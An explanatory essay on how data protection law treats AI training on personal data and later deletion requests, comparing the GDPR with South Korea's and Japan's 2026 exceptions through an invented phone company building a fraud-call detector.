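# Training AI on personal data under public-interest exceptions, and removing the data afterwards

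## What data protection law asks and what training does to data

Under data protection law, an organization needs a legal ground before it trains an AI model on information about identifiable people. Each person's consent is one such ground, and some legislatures have recently added an exception for AI development that serves the public, provided the developer adopts safeguards. People usually keep the right to demand deletion, though, and they may use it long after training has ended. By then the information may be in both the original record and the model. An engineer can find the record in a file or database and erase it, but whatever the model learned from it is spread across the model's parameters and can't be found by searching for the person's name.

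### An invented phone company

In this invented example, a phone company has 500,000 customers and 2,000,000 recorded customer-service calls, four per customer. At the start of every call, the company tells the caller that it records calls to deal with requests and settle disputes. It now wants to train a model to detect fraudulent calls, such as those in which a stranger poses as a customer to take over a phone number, and to summarize each one for the security staff. In the first year, 1,000 customers ask for deletion. They are 0.2 per cent of customers and account for 4,000 of the recordings.

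Real projects come close to this. Before South Korea's parliament passed a standing exception for AI development in August 2026, a temporary scheme let some developers of tools against phone scams use voice recordings containing personal data, normally for two years and at most for four (방, 2026, *AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과*).

### Whose data it is, and on what ground the company may use it

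The phone company is the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. If it hires a cloud firm to run the training on its instructions, that firm is a processor, and customers still address their demands to the company. Both terms come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). South Korea and Japan have their own statutes with similar concepts.

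Personal data is information about a living person who can be identified from it, alone or with other information. A recorded call may still be personal data after the caller's name is cut out, because it contains their voice and perhaps a street name or an account of how they lost a phone on a particular train. A call may also contain personal data about several people, since the company's employee is speaking too and the customer may mention a daughter or a neighbour.

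Sensitive data is personal data with extra legal protection, such as health, biometric, religious or political data. The phone company did not set out to collect any, but it records health data when a customer explains that they missed a payment because of an operation. Under the GDPR, biometric data gets the extra protection when the controller uses it to identify a person uniquely. A stored voiceprint that unlocks an account therefore qualifies, but a call recording does not qualify merely because it contains a voice.

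Pseudonymized data is personal data in which codes replace the direct identifiers, so identifying the person takes extra information. The phone company might swap each customer's name and number for a code and store the key securely in another department. The result is still personal data because the key exists. Anonymous data is information from which nobody could reasonably identify a person, such as a monthly count of fraud calls. Data protection law does not cover it.

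Much therefore depends on what counts as personal data, and the EU is negotiating that definition. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing it so that some data would no longer count as personal even though someone could use it to identify a person. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

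A controller also needs a legal basis, meaning a reason the law accepts for using personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest or under official authority, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party where the person's own interests do not override them. The public-interest basis must be laid down in EU or national law, so the phone company cannot invoke it merely because it believes, even correctly, that catching fraudsters is good for society.

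Under the separate rule of purpose limitation, a controller may not take data that it collected for one purpose and use it for an unrelated one without a further legal ground. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* adds that the controller must tell people the purpose when it obtains their data. The phone company runs into trouble with this rule because the reason it gave callers for recording them, though a good one, did not include training a fraud detector. The GDPR treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. Other new uses need consent, a specific law or a case-by-case assessment of whether the old and new purposes are compatible.

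Individuals hold rights against the controller whichever legal basis it chose, although some of the rights vary with the basis. The relevant chapter of the GDPR, which dataprotection.ro's *Rights of the data subjects* reproduces, includes these four:

- Access: a person may ask whether the controller is using data about them and obtain a copy.
- Correction: a person may require the controller to correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data.
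- Deletion: a person may require the controller to erase their data without undue delay on any of several grounds, for instance that the controller no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully.
- Objection: a person may object, for reasons particular to their situation, to a use that rests on a public-interest task or on legitimate interests, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

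Deletion rights also exist outside the EU. *Machine Unlearning: A Survey* (2023) lists California's Consumer Privacy Act and Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information among the laws that can compel a company to delete private information.

### How recordings become weights

A model is a long calculation whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model weights. Training sets these weights. Suppose the phone company transcribes its calls and trains a language model on the text. Software cuts each transcript into short pieces. Given the pieces so far, the model produces a probability for every possible next piece. The training program then computes an error, which is large if the model gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that would shrink the error.

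In practice the program averages over a batch of examples before it moves anything. One update looks like this:

w_new = w_old − η × (1/B) × [g₁(w_old) + g₂(w_old) + … + g_B(w_old)]

Here w is the list of all the weights, B is the number of transcripts in the batch, and η is a small step size. The term g₁(w_old) is a list with one entry per weight, each measuring how fast the error on transcript 1 rises as that weight increases. With 32 transcripts in a batch, one pass through the phone company's 2,000,000 calls takes 62,500 updates, each of which can change every weight.

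Each weight is a running total of tens of thousands of small changes, so no row in the weights belongs to one customer. A customer's four calls contributed to at most four of those changes per pass, each time mixed with other people's calls, and the total doesn't show whose calls changed it. odo24.pl's *Processing of personal data in the context of artificial intelligence models*, a guide to European regulators' views, similarly describes a typical model as containing parameters that represent probabilistic relationships between the data.

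A contribution can be subtracted from a sum if the other contributions don't depend on it. Suppose a "model" has a single weight, the average length of four calls lasting 2, 4, 6 and 12 minutes. The weight is 6. Removing the longest call gives (4 × 6 − 12) / 3 = 4, which is exactly the average of the other three. The updates in the training formula are not independent in this way, because every g depends on w_old, which already reflects all the earlier batches. If one customer's transcript had been left out of the tenth batch, the weights after that batch would have been different, and so would every later update. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Bourtoule and colleagues, which introduced one of the field's best-known methods, states that making a model forget requires knowing exactly how individual training points contributed to the updates.

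The phone company could always take the crude approach of retraining its model from scratch without the customer's data. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (2024), this takes a lot of computation and time, and both increase with the size of the dataset and the model. If the company retrained after every request, it would train its model 1,000 times in a year.

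### Why some examples survive

After this averaging, many calls have only a faint influence on the weights, but some are memorized, meaning that the weights store specific examples as well as general patterns. The same training procedure produces both. A general rule can predict a greeting that opens a million calls, but a customer's account number follows no rule, so training can reduce the error on it only by fitting the digits themselves. Whether that happens depends partly on the size of the model and how often the number recurs in the data. If a customer read out the same address in all four calls, the training program has four opportunities per pass to fit it.

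*Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a Korea Legislation Research Institute study of the bills that led to the South Korean exception, warns that language models may memorize personal data and expose it over the long term. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data cannot all be treated as anonymous, so authorities must judge case by case.

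Extraction means recovering a training example, or personal data in it, from a trained model. For example, someone might give the phone company's model the opening words of a call and get back the rest of a real call, including an address.

Membership inference means testing whether a given record was in a model's training data. The tester already holds the record and learns only whether it was included, but even that can be damaging. If the company had trained only on fraud victims' calls, finding that a call was included would reveal that the caller was a victim.

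Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Engineers can do this exactly, by retraining all or part of the model, or approximately, by adjusting the existing weights without a guarantee that the result matches retraining. An output filter is a weaker measure that blocks certain content in the model's answers without changing the weights.

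Unlearning does not correspond exactly to the legal right to deletion. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) interprets that right as requiring the removal of both the data and any influence it had on the model. Article 17 of the GDPR does not spell out this demanding requirement. It obliges the controller to erase *personal data*, so under the GDPR much depends on whether the weights still contain any. A customer's calls may have slightly changed how the model detects suspicious requests without leaving anything in it that concerns that customer.

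Unlearning alone may not satisfy the right. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023) describes it as neither necessary nor sufficient, because a controller can retrain the model instead, and one that does unlearn may still need to check that the data belongs to the person asking, audit for leaks and prove that the removal worked. Removal can also create a leak. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* examines what an attacker can learn by comparing a model before and after an unlearning request. In the phone call example, anyone who knew that one of the four calls had been deleted and saw the average fall from 6 to 4 minutes could compute 4 × 6 − 3 × 4 and learn that the deleted call lasted 12 minutes.

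### What an exception lifts and what it leaves in place

An exception for AI training can lift the need for consent, the purpose limit, or the extra protection of sensitive data, but lifting one does not lift the others. KLRI described the South Korean bills as replacing consent with the regulator's approval, so that a developer could use lawfully collected data beyond its original purpose. Japan's new exception for statistical work instead covers sharing personal data with third parties and collecting sensitive data that is already public, according to a company blog post by 日高 (2026), *韓国、AI開発向け個人情報の特例が国会通過*. The phone company would be reusing its own recordings, so relief from a rule on sharing would not solve its main problem. Lifting the purpose limit alone would not necessarily settle what to do with the customer who mentioned an operation. Under the GDPR, health data needs its own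 exception from Article 9, and where that exception rests on a substantial public interest, EU or national law must provide for it and include specific safeguards.

Other duties may still apply even if all three obstacles are removed. The controller must keep the data secure, which matters more once the company has copied two million conversations into one training set. It must also be open about what it is doing. When a controller wants to reuse data that it collected directly from people, the GDPR requires it to tell them the new purpose beforehand, and the only exemption is for people who already know. The exemption for disproportionate effort applies to data from other sources, so it might cover the neighbour whom a customer mentioned, but not the customer.

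The right to deletion may also survive in a changed form. If the company never needed a customer's consent, the customer has no consent to withdraw and loses one common ground for deletion. The customer can still claim that the company no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully, and in some cases can object to its use. The GDPR also lets a controller refuse deletion to the extent that it needs the data for a public-interest task set by law, or for research that deletion would seriously impair. An exception that permits training may therefore also weaken the right to deletion, depending on how legislators drafted it.

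The remaining duties can also conflict with each other. The South Korean regulator's draft rules of November 2026 would require developers to destroy the data once they no longer need it (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*). This is sensible protection against a breach. But if the phone company destroys its transcripts after training and a customer asks for removal six months later, it no longer has the four calls whose influence it would have to remove, or the other customers' calls it would need for retraining. Article 11 of the GDPR might even help the company, because a controller that can show it cannot identify a person is largely exempt from the duties of access, correction and deletion. The exemption ends when the person supplies information that makes identification possible. A customer who gave the model the first line of an old call and got back their own address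 would have a strong case that they had supplied such information.

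## Getting approval under South Korea's 2026 exception

South Korea's exception lets a controller train AI on personal data it collected for another purpose, without asking the people concerned, if the country's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), approves the project first. The National Assembly passed the exception on 20 August 2026 as an amendment adding Articles 28-12 to 28-15 to the Personal Information Protection Act. 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*, reported that the government promulgated the amendment on 8 September and that it takes effect on 9 March 2027.

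### What developers could do before

Purpose limitation applies in South Korea too, so a company that holds customer data under consent or a contract has needed separate consent or some other legal ground to reuse it. The legislature created one such ground in 2020, allowing controllers to use pseudonymized data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. 김, in *「개인정보 보호법」상 "가명처리"와 "개인정보 처리정지권" 해석의 합리화 방안 검토*, adds that under the Act a controller should use anonymous data if that serves the purpose, and pseudonymized data if it does not.

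Replacing names with codes does little harm to a billing table, but hiding identities in video can remove information a model needs. 방 gives the example of self-driving software, which has to learn from how people stand and move and from small signs in the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians. Blurring every face would prevent the software from learning that a pedestrian who glances at an oncoming car is likely to wait.

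For such cases the government has used a regulatory sandbox, the temporary scheme under which some developers already work with raw voice recordings. 권 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* compares a sandbox permit to a licence for an experiment. The permit suspends only the rules it lists. The company must tell users about the permit and its end date, and it stays liable for any damage it causes.

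권, a patent attorney, describes three permits from 2026. On 6 May the Ministry of Science and ICT let developers of delivery robots use original video to make the robots drive more safely. On the same day it approved a system for treating severe injuries that records video in the resuscitation room, where many patients are unconscious. The developers must de-identify the footage and ask the patients for consent afterwards. On 30 July a service against phone scams received a permit to compare, on the handset, callers' voices with features of scammers' voices. 권 agrees that all three serve the public but points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to join an experiment.

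The privacy regulator, the PIPC, argued in its English press release on the vote, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), that exemptions in laws promoting particular industries had not protected privacy well enough. It said permission to use raw personal data belonged in the general privacy statute, under its own supervision.

### The three conditions

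Article 28-12(1) sets three conditions. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee describes them in BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), which goes through the amendment article by article:

- Necessity. It must be difficult to develop the technology with anonymous or pseudonymized data, given the type of data (video, audio, images, code, text) and its relevance to the project.
- Safeguards. The controller must process the data in an environment with technical, managerial and physical protections, or add safeguards that suit particular circumstances such as cloud computing. A presidential decree sets the standard.
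- Purpose and risk. The project must aim to promote the public interest, to protect the interests of the people in the data or of third parties, or to promote social benefit. Whichever aim it has, the risk of unjustifiably infringing anyone's interests must be manifestly low.

BKL states that a controller must satisfy all three conditions, and so does Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026), another law firm's summary, which covers the version that the National Policy Committee approved in May. 방's Korean report on the vote also joins the conditions with "and". Article 28-14 supports this reading because it requires the PIPC to halt a project that fails any one of the conditions, which would make little sense if they were alternatives. The PIPC's English release, however, puts an "or" between the difficulty of using pseudonymized or anonymous data and the need for AI development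 in the public interest. That would let a developer with a worthy aim use raw recordings even if pseudonymized ones would do. The release is an unofficial translation, and the "or" is almost certainly a mistake. A company should write its application from the promulgated Korean text.

An applicant can meet the purpose condition with any one of the listed aims, and "social benefit" is a wider idea than the public interest. BKL advises applicants not to rely on technical improvement or business efficiency alone, and to stress benefits such as safer services, lower social costs or better accessibility. Many commercial products could claim one of those benefits. BKL also reads the condition as requiring only that the purpose *include* one of the listed aims, which leaves room for a company that expects to profit as well. The requirement of manifestly low risk is therefore likely to exclude more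 applications than the list of aims. Min's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* treats low risk as separate from the purpose condition and so counts four conditions.

The exception also covers existing products, because AI development in Article 28-12 includes improving a model's performance. BKL takes this to cover testing as well as training. But the exception permits only new uses of data that the controller collected lawfully. BKL warns that collecting new data, passing data to a third party and working in a regulated sector such as finance each need a separate legal analysis. A start-up with a scam detector therefore gains little from the exception if it has no recordings of its own, unlike a phone company with millions of them.

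### From application to decision

Before applying, the controller checks whether it must carry out a risk factor assessment. A presidential decree will set the criteria, which must take into account the effect on people's rights, the degree of risk, and whether the project involves sensitive data or unique identification information (official numbers such as passport numbers). BKL expects the assessment to cover privacy breaches, discrimination, excessive identification and harm to third parties. The controller submits the results before the PIPC considers the case.

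The PIPC then decides whether the project meets the conditions. According to 방, it convenes an expert committee and rules within 30 days on the first application of its kind, or within 15 days if it has already decided a similar one. It may attach further conditions to protect people's rights and keep the data secure.

The quicker review is open to any technology or service that is substantially identical or similar to one the PIPC has already considered, but two developers can build the same technology from very different data. One hospital group might train dictation software on routine check-ups and another on psychiatric consultations. If the PIPC had already considered the first group's software and compared only the software, the second group's far more sensitive recordings would get half the usual review time. The PIPC could prevent this by requiring a comparison of the data as well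 when it writes the detailed procedure.

After deciding, the PIPC must publish the applicant's identity, the main points it reviewed and a summary of the risk assessment. The controller must add the purpose and type of use to its privacy policy. BKL suggests that applicants consider in advance which trade secrets and security details to keep out of the published material. Because publication follows the decision, the people whose data the project uses may learn of it too late to object to the approval.

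### Which protections the PIPC may set aside

After approval under Article 28-12, the rest of the Act still applies except for any provisions the PIPC disapplies. Article 28-15 lists the provisions it may disapply, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee added wording to make clear that the PIPC must choose among them in each case. BKL and Shin & Kim give the same list. The right-hand column of the table applies the list to the invented phone company.

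| Provision | Subject | Where it would arise |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 18 and 19 | Use and sharing of data beyond the original purpose | Training on calls that the company recorded to settle disputes |
| Articles 20 and 20-2 | Telling people where the data came from and how the controller has used it | Customers, and neighbours whom they mention |
| Article 23 | Sensitive data | A customer who explains a missed payment by an operation |
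| Articles 24 and 24-2 | Unique identification information, including resident registration numbers | Customers who read out a number to prove who they are |
| Articles 25 and 25-2 | Cameras and other devices that record images | Not relevant to calls, but important for delivery robots |
| Article 28-8 | Handing the processing to a contractor overseas | A cloud firm with servers abroad |

Shin & Kim note that the PIPC may set aside Articles 18 and 19 only within the scope of the use that the exception permits. Although those articles restrict sharing as well as use, the phone company could not rely on an approval to sell its transcripts.

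The list does not include the Act's duty to destroy personal data that a controller no longer needs (Article 21), the right to correction and deletion (Article 36) or the right to have processing suspended (Article 37), so all three still apply to an approved project. Shin & Kim wrote about the May version of the bill, but their list matches BKL's list for the version the Assembly passed, and 장 reported that the final editing before promulgation did not change the substance.

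A company might still resist a request for suspension. Article 37 lets a controller refuse where a statute makes special provision, and the company could argue that the exception is such a provision. The argument looks weak, because Article 37 is not among the articles that legislators listed for the PIPC to set aside if it chooses. But disputes over this right have reached the courts before. 김 discusses a ruling on pseudonymized data in which the court treated coding the data and using the coded data as separate acts when it considered how far the right to suspension extended.

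People may struggle to use these rights because they will not know they have a reason to. If the PIPC sets aside Articles 20 and 20-2, the phone company need not notify its customers individually. A customer would have to read the company's privacy policy or the PIPC's website to find out.

### Supervision and stopping

Article 28-13 requires the PIPC to check periodically after approval that the controller is following the terms, and lets it demand documents. Companies will need records showing that they have followed the terms. 장 mentions access controls, usage logs, records of storage and destruction, and the results of internal reviews.

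Article 28-14 gives the grounds on which the PIPC must restrict all of the project's processing of personal data:

- the controller obtained approval by false or improper means
- the project does not meet one of the three conditions
- the controller has not met a condition that the PIPC attached
- the controller has not started processing within six months of approval and has no good reason for the delay
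- circumstances have changed so much that the project clearly cannot achieve its purpose

The controller must then take the necessary measures without delay and report the results. Shin & Kim call the arrangement a "de facto permission regime". The six-month limit stops companies from collecting approvals for possible future use.

The restriction applies to processing personal data, so it has a clear effect if the PIPC steps in during training but much less once training has finished. The company would then have to stop using the recordings, but it could argue that running the finished model involves no personal data.

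### The draft decree and the model weights

Much of the detail will be in the enforcement decree. The PIPC opened a draft to public comment from 23 November 2026 to 4 January 2027 (이, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고*). 박 reported that, besides the duty to destroy data once it is no longer needed, the draft would require the controller to name a person responsible for the data. In a second report, 박 added that developers of high-risk technology would have to assess the risks beforehand and strictly control who can see and use the data.

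Neither report mentions model weights. As with deletion under the GDPR, the duty to destroy data can cover them only if they contain personal data. There is a good case that they do if an outsider can get the fraud detector to produce a customer's address.

Even then, the duty might not apply for years. The phone company stops needing the transcripts once it finishes training and testing, but it needs the weights for as long as it runs the detector. On this reading, it could destroy every recording, keep a model that has memorized some of them, and still comply with the decree for as long as it used the model. A customer who asks for deletion under Article 36 does not have to wait until the company retires the model.

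A rule that the PIPC proposed in February 2022 might offer the company another way to comply. It would apply to personal data whose technical characteristics make permanent deletion extremely difficult. According to Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 일부개정안 입법예고* (2022), a controller that irreversibly anonymized such data would count as having destroyed it. The standard for anonymity takes into account the time, cost and technology that someone would reasonably need to identify a person, including by using other information. The rule seems to suit model weights, because it is hard to delete specific data from them, but the company would have to show that the altered model met the standard. An output filter would not be enough, since it leaves the weights unchanged.

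The PIPC has ordered Alipay to destroy a model built from Kakao Pay customers' data, but that order was a sanction for handling the data unlawfully and did not enforce a routine duty to delete after training. The PIPC could settle whether approved projects must delete their models by adding a sentence on weights to the final decree.

### The objections

Four civic groups, including a committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun and the watchdog group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, opposed the exception in April 2025 (민변 디지털정보위원회·정보인권연구소·진보네트워크센터·참여연대, *원본데이터 활용 사실상 무한정 허용하는 개인정보보호법 개정안 반대 의견서 제출*, 2025). Their objections concerned two bills, one from each main party, which the National Policy Committee later merged into the amendment. The groups argued that developing technology and improving its performance was so broad and abstract a purpose that companies could use raw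 data almost without limit. They also objected that the bills gave the people whose data was used no rights or means of redress.

The enacted version only partly addresses these objections. It names the aims a project must serve, but one of them is social benefit, and improving an existing product still counts as development. People keep their general rights to deletion and suspension, but the four new articles, as the two law firms describe them, add no new way to challenge an approval or claim compensation for harm.

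Opposition continued until the vote. In January 2026, a wider coalition including unions and consumer groups complained in *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개* (2026) that the government's draft AI action plan treated opening raw personal data to a few AI companies as already settled. A week before the bill passed, *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* (Lee, 2026) reported a last attempt to stop it.

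Min, a privacy lawyer, makes a different criticism. Data protection law normally lets controllers make their own judgements within limits that a regulator can enforce, but the amendment gives that judgement to the regulator. Min asks who will supervise the supervisor. When the PIPC checks an approved project, it is also checking its own finding that the risk was manifestly low. To stop the project on that ground, it may have to admit that this finding, possibly made after a 15-day review, was wrong.

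The PIPC's August release did not mention the civic groups. Its chair, Song Kyung Hee, defended the law as a reasonable framework for "an era when AI development leads to national competitiveness", and said that government and businesses would cooperate closely to work out supervision. That may not reassure people who fear that the regulator will be too friendly to applicants. The PIPC's stronger argument is the comparison with the sandbox, where the science ministry, whose job includes promoting the industry, granted the permits that 권 describes. The PIPC is responsible for a statute whose first article, in KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), gives its purpose as protecting the freedom and rights of individuals. Its published decisions should show how seriously it takes that purpose, especially if they include refusals.

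### The phone company applies

The phone company first checks whether it can use all 2,000,000 recordings. It told callers that it was recording them, so it probably collected the calls lawfully. But suppose it also promised to delete recordings after two years, and 300,000 are older than that. It should delete those before it applies, because the PIPC is unlikely to see a company that ignores its own retention limit as low risk.

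The company then describes the project's two aims. Catching impostors who try to take over customers' phone numbers is easy to defend, and the PIPC cites voice-phishing prevention to explain why developers need raw data. Summarizing each call for the security staff looks more like a way to save working hours. The company can explain how faster summaries would protect customers, or it can drop the summaries from the project.

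The PIPC seems most likely to refuse on the necessity condition. The company plans to train on transcripts, and software that replaces the names and numbers with codes usually leaves a scammer's story intact, so the company may not need the originals. It cannot test this on its existing calls, because it does not yet have permission to train on the originals, but it could ask customers to consent to a pilot. If 5,000 agree, it has about 20,000 calls, and its staff can record 100 staged scams as a test. If a model trained on the original transcripts caught 90 of the scams and one trained on coded transcripts caught 89, the PIPC would have good reason to refuse. If the second model caught only 60, the company could argue that it needs the originals.

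The company would have a stronger case on the necessity condition for audio, because hesitation, accent and background noise may help to expose an impostor, and software that disguises the voice may remove them. However, sound recordings also reveal more about the caller, which would somewhat weaken the company's case on risk.

The company should in any case remove the resident registration numbers and account numbers that customers read out. A fraud detector does not need the digits, so the company could hardly claim that it must keep them. Removing them also means that the company does not have to ask the PIPC to set aside the rules on identification numbers, and that the model cannot memorize them. Health details are harder to find because customers mention them in passing and in their own words, so the company should expect to carry out a risk factor assessment because of them.

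The assessment has to cover mistakes as well as leaks. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 2,000,000 genuine calls, staff would treat 20,000 as attempted fraud, and some of those callers could lose access to their phones for a day. 권 argues that sandbox companies should test how they handle false alarms and decide when to stop as thoroughly as they test the technology's performance. The PIPC could reasonably expect the same here, and might also ask how the company will handle the 1,000 customers a year who request deletion. If the company has no answer, the PIPC can refuse, or approve the project on condition that the company builds a removal procedure before training.

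A company that files on 9 March 2027, the first possible day, and waits the full 30 days would have its answer by 8 April. It would have to start processing by 8 October. If its new servers arrive in November, it should apply later. The company also needs a legal ground for using the detector on live calls, because the PIPC's approval covers only developing the model.

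## Using Japan's exception for statistical work

Japan has also dropped the consent requirement for some AI training, but no regulator has to approve the project first. Companies decide for themselves whether their work qualifies, publish what they are doing and answer for mistakes later. Japan's parliament passed the exception on 10 July 2026 in a broad amendment to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. According to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), the government promulgated the amendment on 17 July, and its main provisions will take effect no later than July 2028, on a date the Cabinet has yet to set. Japan's regulator and South Korea's are both called the Personal Information Protection Commission in English, but Japan's is abbreviated to PPC.

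### Which consent rules it lifts

A company in Japan may generally collect and use personal data without consent if it tells people the purpose. According to A&O Shearman, the cases where it does need consent include collecting sensitive data, passing personal data to a third party and changing the stated purpose. The amendment loosens some of these rules. Nakazaki points out in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* that it does not adopt a European-style list of legal bases.

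For statistical work, a company may now collect sensitive data without consent, but only if the data is already public, such as an illness that someone described in a newspaper interview. Data shared under the exception does not have to be public. 渡邉 (2026) reports in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a lawyer's guide to the amendment, that the government confirmed in the Diet that companies and local authorities could receive unpublished medical histories with patients' names attached. Opposition parties moved to exclude sensitive data, but an upper-house committee voted the motion down on 8 July. The health ministry said that a doctor who shares records under the exception may still breach the duty of confidentiality.

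A phone company that trains only on its own calls gains little from the exception, but several phone companies could use it to send their calls to one developer, whose model would then learn from scams that no single company sees often. They could instead hire the developer as a contractor, which requires neither consent nor publication. But a new Article 30-3 forbids contractors to use the data for anything beyond the job they were hired to do, and 渡邉 counts training a model for other clients as a breach. The exception therefore suits a developer that wants to keep the model and sell it.

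### Which AI development counts as statistics

Article 2(13) defines the permitted work as extracting items from a large volume of information, analysing them (for instance by classifying or comparing them), and producing information about the trends or characteristics of the whole. The result must not be information about an individual, and the PPC's rules must list that kind of work as unlikely to harm people's rights.

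On 渡邉's reading, whether AI development fits this definition depends on whether its output relates to a particular individual, whatever the company calls the project. Training a model on a mass of text to learn general patterns can qualify, while software that scores job applicants generally cannot. A tool that tells each user their own health risk needs careful examination.

It is unclear whether the fraud detector qualifies for the exception. In training it learns what scams sound like, which is a trend, but it is then used to judge individual calls. If "output" means the finished model, the project qualifies. If it also includes the model's judgments of callers, the project looks more like scoring individuals, which the government told the Diet is not statistics. The first reading seems better, since the detector judges a new caller by a general pattern and not by anything that caller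 contributed to the training data. The PPC has not yet said which reading is correct.

### What the parties must do

For the phone companies and their developer, the work would run in this order:

1. Check need. A company may share data only if the recipient needs it for the statistical work. The PPC's secretariat (2026), in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②*, proposes to bar the sharing of high-risk data that the work does not need and that is not technically difficult to remove. The phone company could easily drop a column of account numbers. Finding every illness that customers mention in passing is much harder.
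2. Publish. Both parties' names and a description of the work must be public before the data moves. The draft rules would put each deal on a single web page that search engines can index, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*.
3. Sign an agreement. It must state that the sharing takes place under Article 30-2(5). The secretariat also recommends recording what the developer will make, which data it needs and what safeguards it has.
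4. Stay within the notice. The developer may use the data only for the published work and may not pass it on under the exception a second time. It must keep the notice up while it handles the data, and both parties must announce any substantial change in advance.
5. Secure the data. The developer must protect it and supervise staff and contractors. A developer abroad also needs a data protection system that meets Japanese standards.

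Much of the detail is still missing. MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026) reported in August that the Cabinet will set the method for calculating fines and the PPC will write the conditions for the exception, with a draft for public comment in January or February 2027. Under the outline in the secretariat's October paper, only AI models and statistics with no remaining link to particular people would qualify. The developer would need arrangements to prevent misuse and unlawful sharing, keep the data secure, ensure it can't be recovered from the model or statistics, and delete what it no longer needs. The PPC still has to explain how a developer can tell that the link has gone.

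### Penalties for use outside the exception

If the parties skip the notice or the agreement, they lose the exception, and the sharing becomes an ordinary breach of the consent rule. The amendment also introduces Japan's first administrative fines for breaches of this Act. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) sets out five conditions, all of which the PPC must find before it can impose one:

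- the conduct falls into a listed category, which includes breaking the rules of the statistical exception
- the company received money or something else of value for it, or for stopping it
- the company failed to take reasonable care to prevent it
- the harm to people's rights is significant
- it affected more than 1,000 people

One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Amendments to the APPI* (2026) repeats two of the PPC's examples: selling the data unprocessed and using it to run paid advertising for clients.

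The fine equals what the company received. If the developer sold the phone companies' transcripts to a marketing firm for ¥30 million, it would owe about ¥30 million, or nothing if the transcripts covered only 900 customers. If it expected the PPC to catch one such sale in four, it would still gain ¥22.5 million on average, which suggests that the fine alone will not deter a determined seller. The fine is higher for repeat offenders and lower for companies that report themselves. Opposition members called the fines too low and too narrow. The government replied that a first scheme had to start small and that it would reconsider the scheme in the three-yearly review of the Act.

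The phone company also has to monitor the developer. When a member of the upper house asked about a recipient that lied about its plans, the government answered that a provider that had taken reasonable care would probably avoid a fine, but that simply believing the recipient would not count as reasonable care. The company would be prudent to keep a written assessment of the developer and secure a contractual right to audit it.

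The PPC can also order a company to stop and to tell the people affected. The legal scholar Katsuya Uga, interviewed in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), said that the PPC had almost never issued orders, and had issued only one emergency order in twenty years, because the conditions were so strict. The amendment relaxes those conditions.

### Is a trained model a statistic?

The exception is based on the PPC's view, set out in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について* (2025), that making and using statistics that no longer correspond to particular people carries little risk to anyone's rights. This is plainly right for a table of average call lengths, but it is less clear whether it holds for a language model.

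The best argument that training a model counts as statistical processing comes from 高木 (2026), in *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR*, an essay by a Japanese privacy researcher. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, holds that training does not count, because the developer wants the aggregate figures only as a means to a model. 高木 replies that governments also compile censuses in order to use them. The essay traces the European rule to a 1997 Council of Europe recommendation, which allowed general decisions based on statistics but forbade using a person's contributed data against them. On this view, a regression's coefficients and a neural network's weights are both aggregate patterns that differ only in complexity, and any danger arises when someone applies the model to an individual, which other rules cover.

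高木's essay is persuasive about purpose, and the CNIL's test would disqualify a good deal of ordinary statistics, but this does not settle whether a model's weights are in fact aggregate. A regression that predicts call length from ten facts about each customer reduces 500,000 people to eleven numbers, none of which can hold an address. A language model with a billion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes, while the phone company's 2,000,000 transcripts, at roughly 3 kilobytes each, take up 6. Such a model has room for some of the original text, and models do memorize some of their training data, so the difference in complexity matters to whether the weights are aggregate. Simple statistics can have the same problem on a small scale. If only one customer aged 97 lives in a village, the average for customers of that age there is her own data. 高木 leaves re-identification to separate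 safeguards, so the essay's case for treating training as statistics depends on those safeguards working.

### When the model can repeat a record

Suppose the shared detector, given the opening of a call, outputs the rest, including the caller's address. Under a literal reading of the definition, the developer has then produced information about an individual. The exception would not have covered the work, so the phone companies would have shared their calls without the required consent. Releasing the weights might also be a second unlawful disclosure, because they would contain the record.

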